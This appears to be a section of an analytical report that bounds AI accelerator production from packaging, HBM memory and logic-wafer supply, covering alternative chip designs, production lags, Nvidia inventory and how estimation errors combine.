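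Spending shares have a similar weakness as evidence of how much memory was bought. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the four designers' component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, but either larger purchases or higher memory prices could explain the increase.

A dollar series is still useful for comparing customers within a quarter, if they pay similar prices. But it is misleading for counting accelerators across 2025, 2026 and 2027 without a separate price for each year and generation. It would be better if suppliers reported HBM in gigabits or stacks. Micron already does something close to this for DRAM as a whole. For the quarter that ended in August 2025, it reported that DRAM revenue rose 27%, the number of bits sold rose by a low-teens percentage, and prices rose by a low-double-digit percentage.

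## Which accelerators fall outside the CoWoS and memory counts?

Some accelerators use HBM, but a company other than TSMC packages them. A few use neither HBM nor CoWoS. Nvidia now sells one of these, the Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip that Samsung manufactures with all its memory on the logic die. The table shows which bounds would include each design.

| Design | CoWoS bound | HBM bound | TSMC logic bound |
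|---|---|---|---|
| HBM chip; TSMC attaches the dies, ASE or Amkor finishes the package | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HBM chip with TSMC dies; ASE does all the packaging | No | Yes | Yes |
| HBM chip with TSMC dies; Intel does all the packaging | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia L40 and recent gaming cards | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | No | No | No |

### Two companies, one package

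CoWoS has two steps. Chip-on-wafer (CoW) joins the dies and memory to the interposer wafer, and wafer-on-substrate (WoS) then mounts each module on its substrate. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026), ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor have long done the WoS step under licence from TSMC.

Adding a partner's WoS capacity to TSMC's CoW capacity counts the same packages twice. Suppose TSMC attaches dies to 100,000 interposer wafers a month and sends 40,000 of them to ASE for the final step. The two capacities add up to 140,000 wafers, but they produce only 100,000 wafers' worth of accelerators. UMC sells interposers to packaging companies, so its wafers and ASE's may also be the same ones. Chen and Chen, in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*, list ASE, Amkor and UMC together as companies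 expanding CoWoS capacity, but simply adding up the three could count some wafers twice.

In August 2026, TrendForce relayed a report that TSMC would also send much more of the CoW step to ASE and others. Those companies' lines add capacity, but whether to add them to TSMC's total depends on what the total covers. A figure for the tools in TSMC's own plants leaves them out, while a figure for all the CoWoS wafers TSMC sells may already include them.

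A chip designer can also bypass TSMC's packaging lines by having TSMC ship the finished logic wafers to ASE or SPIL, which then do both packaging steps. ASE and SPIL were spending part of their 2026 budgets on CoW lines for this purpose, with backing from customers such as AMD. The report names no accelerator that they package this way.

CoWoS also has rival processes. ASE's own, FoCoS (Fan-Out Chip on Substrate), connects dies through thin layers of copper wiring instead of a full silicon interposer. In July 2026, TrendForce cited industry sources who said ASE had raised its prices for CoWoS and FoCoS work by more than 20%, which suggests its lines were busy. Powertech, another Taiwanese packaging company, has a process comparable to CoWoS-L and large orders from several US designers of AI chips, according to TrendForce, which doesn't name the designers. Samsung's I-Cube puts logic and HBM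 on a silicon interposer, as CoWoS-S does, and Baidu chose it for its first Kunlun accelerator in 2019. There seem to be no public capacity figures for Powertech's process or Samsung's. In China, SJ Semiconductor was also expanding, according to DIGITIMES.

### How much packaging happens outside TSMC?

Estimates of TSMC's share run from about 70% to 90%. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that a single firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that accelerators need. Akimitsu also scores packaging at 8,100 on a standard index of market concentration, but this appears to be the same rounded estimate in another form, since the index is the sum of the squared market shares and 90 squared is 8,100.

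The low end comes from a June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast that global capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging would reach 1.313 million wafers in 2026, with TSMC's capacity growing by 26% to 88,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. That implies TSMC would average about 79,000 a month, or 950,000 over the year, leaving 365,000 (28%) for other companies. TSMC then expanded much faster than forecast. If its capacity rose to the 140,000 a month that TrendForce reports for the end of 2026, and the other companies kept to the forecast, their share would be about 22%.

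In DIGITIMES's later figures for 2027, ASE and Amkor have 18% of the combined wafers, and companies other than TSMC package about 3.7 million high-end accelerators, or 14% of the total. These shares must differ partly because the sources define advanced packaging differently, and partly because some lines run below full capacity.

A bound based on TSMC alone is therefore already too low for a world total. An inspector who applied it to the 2027 forecast would conclude that 3.7 million legitimate accelerators could not exist. The memory bound includes these accelerators if they use HBM.

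### Intel's EMIB

Intel's alternative to CoWoS is the Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB). Intel embeds silicon bridges in the package substrate only where neighbouring dies need dense wiring, and ordinary substrate wiring carries the other connections. CoWoS-L also uses silicon bridges, but they sit inside an interposer mounted on the substrate, whereas EMIB has no interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical copper connections through the bridges, so power can reach the dies directly instead of going around the bridges. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps* describes plans for packages 12 times the reticle limit with more than 24 HBM stacks.

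EMIB has no interposer wafer, so "wafers per month" is the wrong unit for its capacity. An analyst would need Intel's capacity in packages, which Intel doesn't seem to publish. Intel says it has shipped more than 150 million units with EMIB or Foveros, its die-stacking method, but that figure isn't much help because most of its recent PC and server processors use one or both.

Few AI accelerators had used EMIB by the end of 2026. One was Intel's own Data Center GPU Max, which used it with HBM in the Aurora supercomputer. But in June, Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028* found no named outside AI customer in volume production with either EMIB or Foveros. On 4 December, Intel said it had begun initial production of a 9-reticle EMIB-T package and had qualified HBM from three suppliers for it, according to 聯合新聞網's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位*.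 Intel expects production to increase rapidly in 2027 and plans to spend $2.7 billion over two years on equipment for its packaging plants in Malaysia. Amkor is also adding EMIB assembly lines with Intel, so the same lines could appear in both companies' totals.

Intel named Amazon's cloud division, Cisco and Microsoft as EMIB customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, the Microsoft agreement doesn't specify any chips, volumes or dates. Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft will EMIB von Intel Foundry verwenden* describes Microsoft's Maia accelerators as likely candidates for EMIB. The next Maia chip, Maia 300, is due in 2027 with compute dies from TSMC and eight stacks of HBM4.

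Google's reported plans are larger. Shilov (2026) writes in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* that Google has chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for a future TPU codenamed Humufish, and according to the June report, Google has booked Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. None of these TPUs would appear in a count of CoWoS wafers, but their memory use would be hard to miss. If each had only the 192 GB of a TPU v7, together they would need 576 million GB of HBM, about a quarter of the estimated world supply in 2025.

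### Accelerators with memory on the chip

To see what a designer gives up by leaving out HBM, it helps to know why accelerators have it. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, along with stored data about the conversation so far. The time per token therefore has a lower limit:

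$$t \ge \frac{\text{weights} + \text{stored context}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI*, apply this to a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. An H100 reads 3.35 TB per second, so each token takes at least 21 milliseconds, and one user gets at most 48 tokens per second. Serving many users at once raises the total output but doesn't speed up any user's answer.

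SRAM, the memory built into the logic die, is much faster than HBM but takes up far more silicon per byte. The Groq 3 LPU reads its SRAM at about 150 TB per second, some 45 times the H100's rate, but holds only 0.5 GB. The 70 GB of weights would need 140 LPUs, and each conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up another 20 GB. A full rack of 256 LPUs has 128 GB, enough for the weights and two such conversations, while a single B300, with 288 GB, can hold the weights and ten.

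In practice, the speed advantage is smaller than the bandwidth suggests, because the chips also have to exchange data. Ali and colleagues collected published speeds for models of this size: 284 tokens per second for each user on the first Groq chip, 2,100 on Cerebras's WSE-3, and roughly 30 to 200 from services that use GPUs. (The figures come from different tests, and the Cerebras one is the company's own.)

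### What has Nvidia shipped since the Groq deal?

Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire much of its staff. Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* splits this into $17 billion for the licence and $3 billion in Nvidia stock for the engineers who moved. The first product is the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs that works alongside a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack.

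Nvidia announced in late August 2026 that LPX was in full production (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia Groq 3 LPX enters full production for faster agentic AI inference*). The first customer was Nebius, a cloud company, but the order size and delivery schedule were not public (권, 2026, *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객*). Groq, now a cloud company, said that it was among the first to adopt the racks. There seems to be no public count of racks shipped.

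Each LPU performs up to 1.23 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, 0.62 times the H100's rate. A rack therefore counts as about 159 H100e, compared with about 180 for a GB200 NVL72 rack. Samsung makes all the LPUs on its 4 nm process, so none of the three TSMC and HBM counts includes them.

The only remaining bound is the world's supply of advanced logic wafers outside TSMC. TSMC made about 3.45 million 5 nm and 3 nm wafers in 2025. If that was 90% of the world total, the middle of Epoch AI's range, other companies made about 380,000. If the LPU's die has the same size and yield as the H100's, each wafer produces 43 usable LPUs, so a year's wafers could have made at most 16 million, with about 10 million H100e of computing. The true limit must be far lower because Samsung and Intel use most of those wafers for other things, but we would need Samsung's customer records to know by how much.

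### One wafer, one processor

A Cerebras processor doesn't need an interposer or HBM, but it does need a whole TSMC wafer. The logic bound becomes very simple. With one die per wafer ($d = 1$) and one die per processor ($k = 1$), it is

$$L = W\,y\,q$$

so a thousand wafers can give at most a thousand processors, however well Cerebras repairs defects.

Converting processor counts into computing power is harder. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second for the WSE-3, which includes a speedup from skipping zeros. Nvidia advertises 1.979 quadrillion for the H100 with such a speedup, so one WSE-3 would count as 63 H100s. But the two companies' speedups may differ, so 63 is best read as a ceiling. For comparison, a wafer of H100 dies gives about 43 H100e, and a wafer of Blackwell dies gives about 54.

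Counting wafers can also miss a change in speed. In August 2026, Cerebras announced the CS-4, which uses the same 5 nm silicon as its predecessor but has better power delivery and cooling. According to Ali and colleagues, the company claims twice the computing power per wafer. If that is right, an analyst who kept using 63 H100e per wafer would underestimate the CS-4's computing power by half, even with a correct wafer count.

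Cerebras has disclosed an agreement to supply OpenAI with 750 MW of inference capacity. A system with one WSE-3 processor uses 23 to 25 kW, so 750 MW could power 30,000 to 33,000 systems if no electricity went to anything else. At 63 H100e each, that is about 2 million H100e. The real figure should be lower, and delivery will take time, but the amount is not trivial for one customer when compared with the 3 million Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, which come to about 7.5 million H100e.

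All of those processors would need only about 1.5% of the 5 nm wafers that TSMC made in 2025. Uncertainty about wafer prices alone changes the estimate of TSMC's output by more than ten times that amount. The logic bound still applies to Cerebras, but an outsider couldn't use it to tell whether Cerebras had made 3,000 processors or 33,000.

### Ordinary memory and gaming cards

Other accelerators replace HBM with cheaper memory, either GDDR, which is used in graphics cards, or LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. Both come in ordinary packages that sit on the circuit board near the processor, so neither needs an interposer. Intel's Crescent Island, which customers were testing in late 2026, has 160 GB of LPDDR. Qualcomm's AI200 and the earlier versions of MTIA, Meta's in-house accelerator, also use LPDDR. Nvidia's L40, a data-centre GPU from 2023, uses GDDR.

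A memory bound for these products would be useless because HBM is only about a fifth of the world's DRAM production, and the rest goes into billions of phones, computers and cars.

L40 sales are small but hard to separate out. Epoch AI sets them to zero for lack of data, although one analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, which would be 5 to 8% of Nvidia's compute revenue that fiscal year. Epoch AI attributes this revenue to other GPUs, mainly H100s, so its H100 count is slightly too high, which partly makes up for the missing L40s. Sales of LPX racks could cause a similar error from late 2026. An analyst who divides all of Nvidia's compute revenue by the prices of Blackwells and Rubins would count LPU revenue as sales of HBM accelerators, and so include accelerators and memory that were never made.

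Gaming cards are a much larger gap. Epoch AI deliberately excludes them, though it notes that some people use them for AI. Nvidia's Graphics segment, which includes them, had revenue of $9.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is only 9% of Compute & Networking revenue, but gaming cards offer far more computing per dollar. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 in 2022 at $1,599, and its specified 8-bit speed is up to a third of an H100's. A billion dollars would buy about 625,000 of these cards, with up to 210,000 H100e of computing, but only 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each.

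If the whole $9.8 billion had been spent on cards like this, they would have added about 2 million H100e in one quarter. That is an extreme case, since the segment includes other products and people bought most of the cards to play games. It makes sense to leave the cards out of an estimate of the computing that AI companies use, but there is less reason to leave them out of a bound on how much computing someone could assemble.

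### How much of the world's AI computing is missing?

Epoch AI judges that the designers missing from its dataset, such as Microsoft, Meta and Cerebras, account for under 10% of the world's AI computing stock. It hasn't modelled these companies' sales, so the figure is a judgement rather than a sum of their output. The dataset has estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon.

Broadcom helps several companies make custom accelerators, so its revenue from that work offers a partial check. Epoch AI estimates this revenue at about $13 billion in 2025, roughly 90% of it from Google, which means the other customers spent around $1.3 billion. If they paid the same per H100e as Google does for the TPU v7 (about $12,000 for 2.3 H100e), they received about 250,000 H100e. That is about 3% of the 7.5 million in Nvidia's first 3 million Blackwells. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware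 Accelerators for Large Language Models*, cite estimates that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue, which leaves little for small designers after Google's and Amazon's chips are counted.

So "under 10%" looks reasonable for 2025, but it may not hold in later years. Epoch AI cites a forecast that Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue will fall to 78% in 2026, which would more than double other customers' share. Cerebras's agreement with OpenAI is also large compared with the 2025 figures.

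However, the 10% is not an estimate of what the input bounds miss. The memory bound will include Microsoft's Maia 300, which will use HBM, even though Microsoft is missing from Epoch AI's list. Nvidia is on the list, but no bound based on TSMC or HBM includes its LPUs. The 10% also leaves out gaming cards, because they come from a designer on the list.

### Could someone switch designs to avoid a count?

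The easiest switch would be to use HBM accelerators packaged by a company that inspectors weren't watching. This wouldn't reduce performance, but it would get around only the packaging bound. The evader would still need HBM, and three companies make nearly all of it.

Avoiding both counts takes more resources. The table compares what each option would need to match the 8-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. The Cerebras row again uses the ceiling of 63 H100e.

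| Product | Number needed | Total memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 8,000 TB |
| Groq 3 LPU | 161,000 | 80 TB |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 1,600 | 70 TB |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 300,000 | 7,200 TB |

The chips with on-die memory have about 1% as much memory as H100s. They can answer users quickly but can hold only a few models or long conversations at a time. That is a serious handicap in training, which requires storing several numbers for every weight. 권 reports that Nvidia itself considers LPX relatively unsuited to training. Cerebras gets around this with an external memory store that streams a large model onto the wafer in pieces. An evader who wanted to train large models without HBM would therefore do better with Cerebras processors than with LPUs.

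Software is another obstacle, though not a permanent one. In *WaferLLM*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran language models on Cerebras's older WSE-2. Their program ran 100 to 400 times faster on it than two existing systems designed for other kinds of chip, so moving software across unchanged would waste almost all of the processor's capacity. They needed only about 9,000 lines of new code to fix this. With their program, the WSE-2 generated text 39 times faster than an A100, Nvidia's accelerator from the same manufacturing generation, and was 1.7 times as energy-efficient. These ratios imply that the WSE-2 used about 23 times as much power, so much of the gain came from using far more silicon. For the larger models, they could test only some of the layers, because the WSE-2 has just 40 GB of memory.

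The 300,000 gaming cards have nearly as much total memory as the 100,000 H100s and need no new chip design, but they exchange data much more slowly. An RTX 4090 has only a standard computer connection of 64 GB per second, while an H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 GB per second. Each card has 24 GB of memory, so even the 70 GB model has to be split among at least three of them. Training a large model requires constant exchanges among thousands of processors, so the cards would spend much of their time waiting for data. They would be far more useful for running many copies of a small model. At 450 W each, the cards would also need 135 MW, almost twice as much as the H100s.

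How much performance a chip loses without HBM also depends on the task. Patel and Singh explain that computing speed limits how fast a processor reads a long prompt, because it uses each weight many times after loading it. Memory bandwidth limits how fast it generates the answer. A chip with GDDR or LPDDR can therefore be good at reading prompts but slow at generating answers, while an LPU is the reverse. Companies have begun to combine chips suited to each task. Nvidia pairs LPX with Vera Rubin, and Amazon uses Trainium3 to read prompts and Cerebras processors to generate the answers. Anyone who copied those systems would still need HBM accelerators for half of the work, and the memory count would include them.

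An evader who wanted new chips instead of existing ones would also have to design them and find a foundry. TSMC and Samsung would know who ordered the wafers, even if an outside analyst didn't. Gaming cards avoid that problem because millions of people already have a reason to buy them.

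## How long does an accelerator take to make, and what sits in stock?

An accelerator takes about five months to make, from blank logic wafer to finished package. Output has grown so quickly that a production ceiling can be far off if it is calculated with inputs from the wrong months. Finished accelerators can also sit in stock for months, and Nvidia alone had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025.

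### From blank wafer to running server

| Stage | Central time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating the logic wafer | 12 weeks | Often longer |
| Testing and dicing the wafer | 2 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| Packaging, final assembly and testing | 8 weeks | 6–10 weeks |
| Assembling servers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Installing them at a large cloud company | 1–2 months | Unknown |

The 12 weeks in the first row is a rule of thumb for advanced processes. It is the least certain of the factory-stage figures because foundries rarely disclose how long a particular chip takes. The next two rows use Epoch AI's figures. Together the three stages take 22 weeks.

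Memory makers produce the HBM in parallel. Epoch AI assumes the stacks go into a package about eight weeks before sale, but gives a range of 8 to 16 weeks. The upper end makes sense because stacks have to arrive before packaging starts and can wait in storage.

There is little evidence on the last two stages. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia claims that its largest cloud customers brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about one month, twice as fast as Grace Blackwell systems, which implies about two months for Blackwell. It is unclear whether these times are counted from the arrival of the racks, and a customer still waiting for a building or a power connection could take much longer.

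### Five dates for one accelerator

"Produced" could refer to several points on this timeline. Suppose TSMC starts a wafer on 1 July 2025 and each factory stage takes the central time in the table.

| Meaning of "produced" | Date | Figures that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer started | 1 July 2025 | Wafer capacity |
| Wafer completed | 23 September 2025 | TSMC's wafer revenue |
| Package completed | 2 December 2025 | Factory output |
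| Accelerator sold | December 2025 | Designers' revenue |
| Accelerator switched on | February 2026 or later | Working data-centre capacity |

The same accelerator could be counted in the third quarter of 2025, the fourth quarter, or 2026, depending on which event is used to date it. Package completion is the best date for a production count, because no accelerator exists before then and later dates depend on customers as well as factories. But there is little public data on package completion, so analysts usually start from sales and work backwards to when the maker used each input.

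### Matching sales to inputs

Epoch AI dates each input to match how it estimates supply. It estimates logic supply from TSMC's revenue on shipped wafers, so it counts a wafer when TSMC completes it, about 10 weeks (range 8 to 14) before the accelerator is sold. It estimates packaging supply from the capacity of the production lines, so it counts a package when it enters the line, about 8 weeks before sale, and counts HBM at the same point. Packaging and testing also take about 8 weeks, so the method assumes that a finished accelerator sells almost immediately. Epoch AI adds unsold stock separately.

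Accelerators sold in the first 10 of a quarter's 13 weeks use logic wafers completed in the previous quarter. If sales are even, these accelerators make up 77% of the quarter's sales (10/13), so Epoch AI assigns that share of the logic to the previous quarter and the remaining 23% to the quarter of sale. The same reasoning would put 62% of packaging and HBM (8/13) in the previous quarter, but Epoch AI uses a simpler split, with two-thirds in the previous quarter and one-third in the quarter of sale.

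If $S_t$ is the number of accelerators sold in quarter $t$, and $f$ is the share whose inputs came from the quarter before, then the number whose inputs the maker used in quarter $t$ is

$$U_t = f S_{t+1} + (1-f) S_t$$

For example, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 volume was 335,000 in the last quarter of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the next quarter. The packaging used in the last quarter of 2025 was therefore enough for two-thirds of 390,000 plus one-third of 335,000, or about 372,000 accelerators, which is 11% more than that quarter's volume. The projection for 2026 accounts for 70% of this packaging estimate.

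Epoch AI's other estimate of the logic share uses a 16-week lag, which can also be right if it is measured from a point during fabrication rather than from the finished wafer. If fabrication takes 12 weeks and TSMC finishes a wafer 10 weeks before sale, the wafer is about halfway through fabrication 16 weeks before sale.

The 10-week lag better suits supply figures based on TSMC's revenue, which comes from completed wafers. With Epoch AI's quarterly wafer estimates, a 10-week lag before 2025 sales gives a supply of about 3.64 million advanced wafers, and a 16-week lag gives 3.48 million. The difference is only about 5% because most of those wafers went into products whose output grew more slowly than that of accelerators. A six-week error would matter more for packaging and memory.

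### What a wrong lag costs

If output grows by a factor of $g$ each year, inputs from $m$ months too late overstate it by a factor of

$$g^{m/12}$$

The computing power of AI accelerators sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a four-month timing error changes the quarterly figure by a factor of $2.5^{1/3}$, or 1.36.

Suppose a maker finishes accelerators worth 1 million H100e in a quarter and uses up all its inputs. An analyst who uses input figures from four months too late calculates a ceiling of 1.36 million, which leaves room for 360,000 undeclared H100e. Figures from four months too early give a ceiling of 740,000, so more than a quarter of the maker's actual output appears impossible.

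| Error | Ceiling if inputs are too late | Ceiling if inputs are too early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% too high | 7% too low |
| 6 weeks | 11% too high | 10% too low |
| 10 weeks | 19% too high | 16% too low |
| 4 months | 36% too high | 26% too low |

Using both ends of each lag's range would avoid most of the false alarms, at the cost of a looser bound.

The 2.5-fold growth is in computing power. The number of packages grows more slowly because each new generation is faster, so the same lag causes a smaller error in a package count. But a single product can grow much faster than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs rose by about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a one-month error in the lag changes the TPU count by 18%.

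### What was in Nvidia's $21.4 billion of inventory?

An analyst can use lags to work out when the maker used the inputs for accelerators it later sold. To estimate production up to a given date, the analyst also needs to know how much was unfinished or unsold on that date. Nvidia's balance sheet for 25 January 2026 lists $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of work in progress and $8.8 billion of finished goods.

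These figures are recorded at cost, so Epoch AI divides them by its estimate of what each accelerator costs to make. Dividing by the selling price of a Blackwell would give far too few units. To exclude networking equipment, gaming cards and other products, Epoch AI assumes that data-centre GPUs make up the same share of inventory as of revenue, 70 to 80%. If Nvidia earns a higher margin on these GPUs than on its other products, their share of inventory will be lower than their share of revenue.

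The illustrative conversion below uses a 75% share and the component prices and yields from earlier sections. A B300 then costs about $7,500: $4,800 for memory, $900 for its two logic dies, $1,200 for packaging and $600 for other parts. A B200 has less memory and costs about $5,900.

| Inventory | Balance | GPU share | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8bn | $2.85bn | Memory for 330,000 B300s |
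| Work in progress | $8.8bn | $6.6bn | 1.25 million unfinished Blackwells |
| Finished goods | $8.8bn | $6.6bn | 700,000 H200s and 590,000 Blackwells |

**Raw materials** are parts that Nvidia has received but not started to use. Epoch AI assumes that HBM makes up 30 to 70% of the GPU share, with a central value of 50%. That gives about $1.4 billion of memory, which at $15 per gigabyte is enough for 330,000 B300s. These accelerators have not been built yet, so the figure belongs in an account of memory but not in a count of accelerators produced.

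**Work in progress** consists partly of unpackaged logic dies from TSMC, which cost about $800 a pair. The rest has entered packaging and contains expensive memory. Epoch AI estimates that 70% of the units are in this second group, because packaging and final testing take up most of a chip's time as work in progress. If 80% of the units are B300s and the rest are B200s, the average cost per unit across both groups is about $5,270, so $6.6 billion of work in progress corresponds to 1.25 million units. About 880,000 of them have already used memory and packaging.

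Epoch AI's other calculation splits the units equally between the two groups. That lowers the average cost to about $4,000 and raises the total to 1.65 million units, almost a third more. The number of units that have used memory and packaging falls only slightly, to 830,000, because those units still account for most of the total cost. The choice of split therefore affects the estimate for logic dies much more than the estimate for memory and packaging, the inputs that were scarce in 2025. Either split could be badly wrong for a company that keeps a large die bank, as Nvidia did in 2023 and Huawei has done.

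**Finished goods** included the 700,000 H200s. At Epoch AI's cost of $3,480 each, they account for about $2.4 billion of the $6.6 billion. The remaining $4.2 billion is enough for 590,000 Blackwells if three-quarters of them are B300s. If every finished product in inventory were a data-centre GPU, the number of Blackwells would rise to about 900,000. Dividing the $6.6 billion by a selling price of $40,000 would give only 165,000 accelerators of all types.

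Once the next quarter's sales are known, adding unfinished units to them can count the same accelerators twice. Epoch AI had AMD's sales for the first quarter of 2026 when it estimated AMD's use of inputs in 2025, so it left out December's work in progress, most of which had presumably become accelerators sold in that quarter. It added finished accelerators still unsold in March, although AMD's accounts don't separate them from server CPUs. Epoch AI assumes that AI accelerators made up 15 to 70% of the $2.5 billion of finished goods, a range too wide to give a useful count.

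### Two stocks of unsold accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that the April 2025 export restrictions stranded 600,000 to 700,000 H20s. It divides a $1.9 billion write-down, a reduction in the recorded value of inventory, by the cost of an H20. The estimate implies a cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 per chip. Independent reports give the same range for the number of chips.

The estimate also depends on which accounting figure is used. In its results for the quarter that ended in July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) gives the total H20 charge as $4.5 billion. Dividing that by the same unit cost would give 1.4 to 1.7 million H20s. The difference presumably reflects orders for parts that Nvidia no longer needed rather than finished chips.

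Write-downs are also hard to find in published totals. A summary of Nvidia's accounts by Game Industry Library (2025) lists inventory provisions of $3.6 billion for the nine months to October 2025, up from $876 million a year earlier, but doesn't divide them by product. Once Nvidia has written down a chip, it may carry that chip in inventory at zero value. The conversion of the $21.4 billion could therefore miss hundreds of thousands of H20s still in a warehouse.

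Nvidia reversed $180 million of the H20 charge in the following quarter. If all of that was for finished chips, it represents about 60,000 of them. H20 sales were insignificant in the quarter after that, according to a copy of Nvidia's financial commentary published by Boardroom Alpha, so most of the stock was probably still unsold in October 2025.

Nvidia also held H200s, which it still expected to sell. Reuters, as cited by Epoch AI, reported about 700,000 in inventory at the end of 2025, probably intended for China once the United States approved exports. Nobody outside Nvidia seems to know when they were made. Epoch AI assigns 45% of them to the third quarter of 2025 and the rest to the other three quarters. It reasons that Nvidia would not have held popular chips for long, and that by late 2025 Blackwell was taking over production capacity.

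The two stocks total 1.3 to 1.4 million packages. At H100 size, they would have needed about 50,000 packaging wafers, almost 8% of TSMC's estimated capacity in 2025. The H20s add only about 100,000 H100e of computing power, while the H200s add 700,000.

Stranded chips can later be sold and appear in sales figures. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X, another accelerator affected by export controls, in the second quarter of 2025. It reversed $360 million of this write-down in the fourth quarter, after receiving export licences and selling some of the chips. Epoch AI counts the whole batch when AMD made it and excludes the later sales to avoid counting the same chips twice.

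### Inventory in 2026

Nvidia's inventory doubled from $10.1 billion in January 2025 to $21.4 billion in January 2026, then reached $31.6 billion on 26 July. The latest rise roughly matched the growth in Nvidia's cost of sales, so it does not necessarily mean that accelerators were piling up. January's inventory was equal to about 14 weeks of the following quarter's cost of sales. July's was also equal to about 14 weeks, based on the revenue and gross margin Nvidia reported for the quarter to October.

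The inventory's composition changed more. *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that raw materials and work in progress made up 78% of the July total, up from 42% a year earlier, as Nvidia bought scarce memory ahead of Vera Rubin. That share comes to about $24.6 billion, almost double the $12.6 billion of six months earlier.

The extra $12 billion is hard to convert into a number of accelerators. If 75% of it is for GPUs and consists entirely of HBM4 at $600 a stack, it could equip about 1.9 million Rubins that had not yet entered packaging. If it consists of unfinished Blackwells in the same mix as in January, it represents about 1.7 million units already in production. It is probably some of each, and higher component costs would lower both estimates.

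Finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to about $7 billion over the same six months. The remaining $7 billion could still include the $2.4 billion of H200s, so we can't tell from the balance sheet whether Nvidia had sold them. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that the US Commerce Department released new export controls in November 2026. These made a sale to China no easier, but Nvidia could still have sold the H200s elsewhere.

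Nvidia also had $390 billion of supply commitments in October 2026, more than three times as much as two quarters earlier. These are agreements to buy memory, packaging and other inputs over several years. Most of those inputs have not been made yet, so adding the commitments to inventory would overstate what is in stock.

### Why Google's and Amazon's unfinished chips are hard to see

Google and Amazon rely on outside companies to arrange the manufacture of their accelerators, so unfinished chips don't appear on their balance sheets. These chips are presumably on the books of partners such as Broadcom, where outsiders can't separate them from work for other customers. Chips that Google and Amazon already own are also hard to identify in the accounts of such large companies.

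One of Epoch AI's calculations assumes that the two companies' accelerators go straight into use, so it makes no inventory adjustment for them. Epoch AI acknowledges that this probably understates how much memory and packaging they consume. The other calculation works backwards from an estimate of the next quarter's deliveries.

For Google, Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026. It subtracts 40% for networking chips and attributes 85% of the remainder to TPUs, which leaves about $5.5 billion. From this, it estimates 441,000 TPUs in the first calendar quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000.

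Three methods of projecting Trainium2's growth gave roughly 390,000 accelerators for Amazon, but Epoch AI allows for an error of 30% in either direction. With the two-thirds split, the packaging used for Amazon's chips in the last quarter of 2025 could therefore have been enough for 294,000 to 450,000 accelerators.

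## How do the errors in the inputs combine?

Each bound is a product of several estimates, so their relative errors multiply. The packaging bound for B200s in 2025 is 645,000 wafers times 16 packages per wafer times a 90% yield, or 9.3 million accelerators. Suppose the true capacity could differ from the estimate by 7%, the packages per wafer by 6% (one package in 16), and the yield by 5%. If all three are higher by these amounts, the true bound is 1.07 × 1.06 × 1.05 = 1.19 times the estimate, or 11.1 million, and if all three are lower, it is 7.7 million.

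Three unrelated errors will seldom all point the same way. If they are independent and fairly small, their relative standard deviations (a measure of the typical size of an error) combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{\sigma_P}{P} \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{\sigma_C}{C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_p}{p}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_q}{q}\right)^2}$$

Input errors with standard deviations of 7%, 6% and 5% combine to give a standard deviation of 10.5% in the total, or about a million accelerators. The largest error contributes the most. Knowing the yield exactly would remove the 5% error, but would only reduce the combined figure to 9.2%.

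The same rule applies when a formula divides by an uncertain quantity. The memory bound divides revenue by price, so a 13% error in the price of memory and a 5% error in revenue combine to about 14%. Even exact revenue figures would only reduce this to 13%.

### The lower of two uncertain bounds

Now suppose that packaging allows 8 million accelerators, with a standard deviation of 15%, and memory allows 8.5 million, with a standard deviation of 20%. Suppose also that the errors in these two bounds are independent and normally distributed. We can ignore logic, which allows 80 million, because it would still allow 16 million even if that figure were five times too high.

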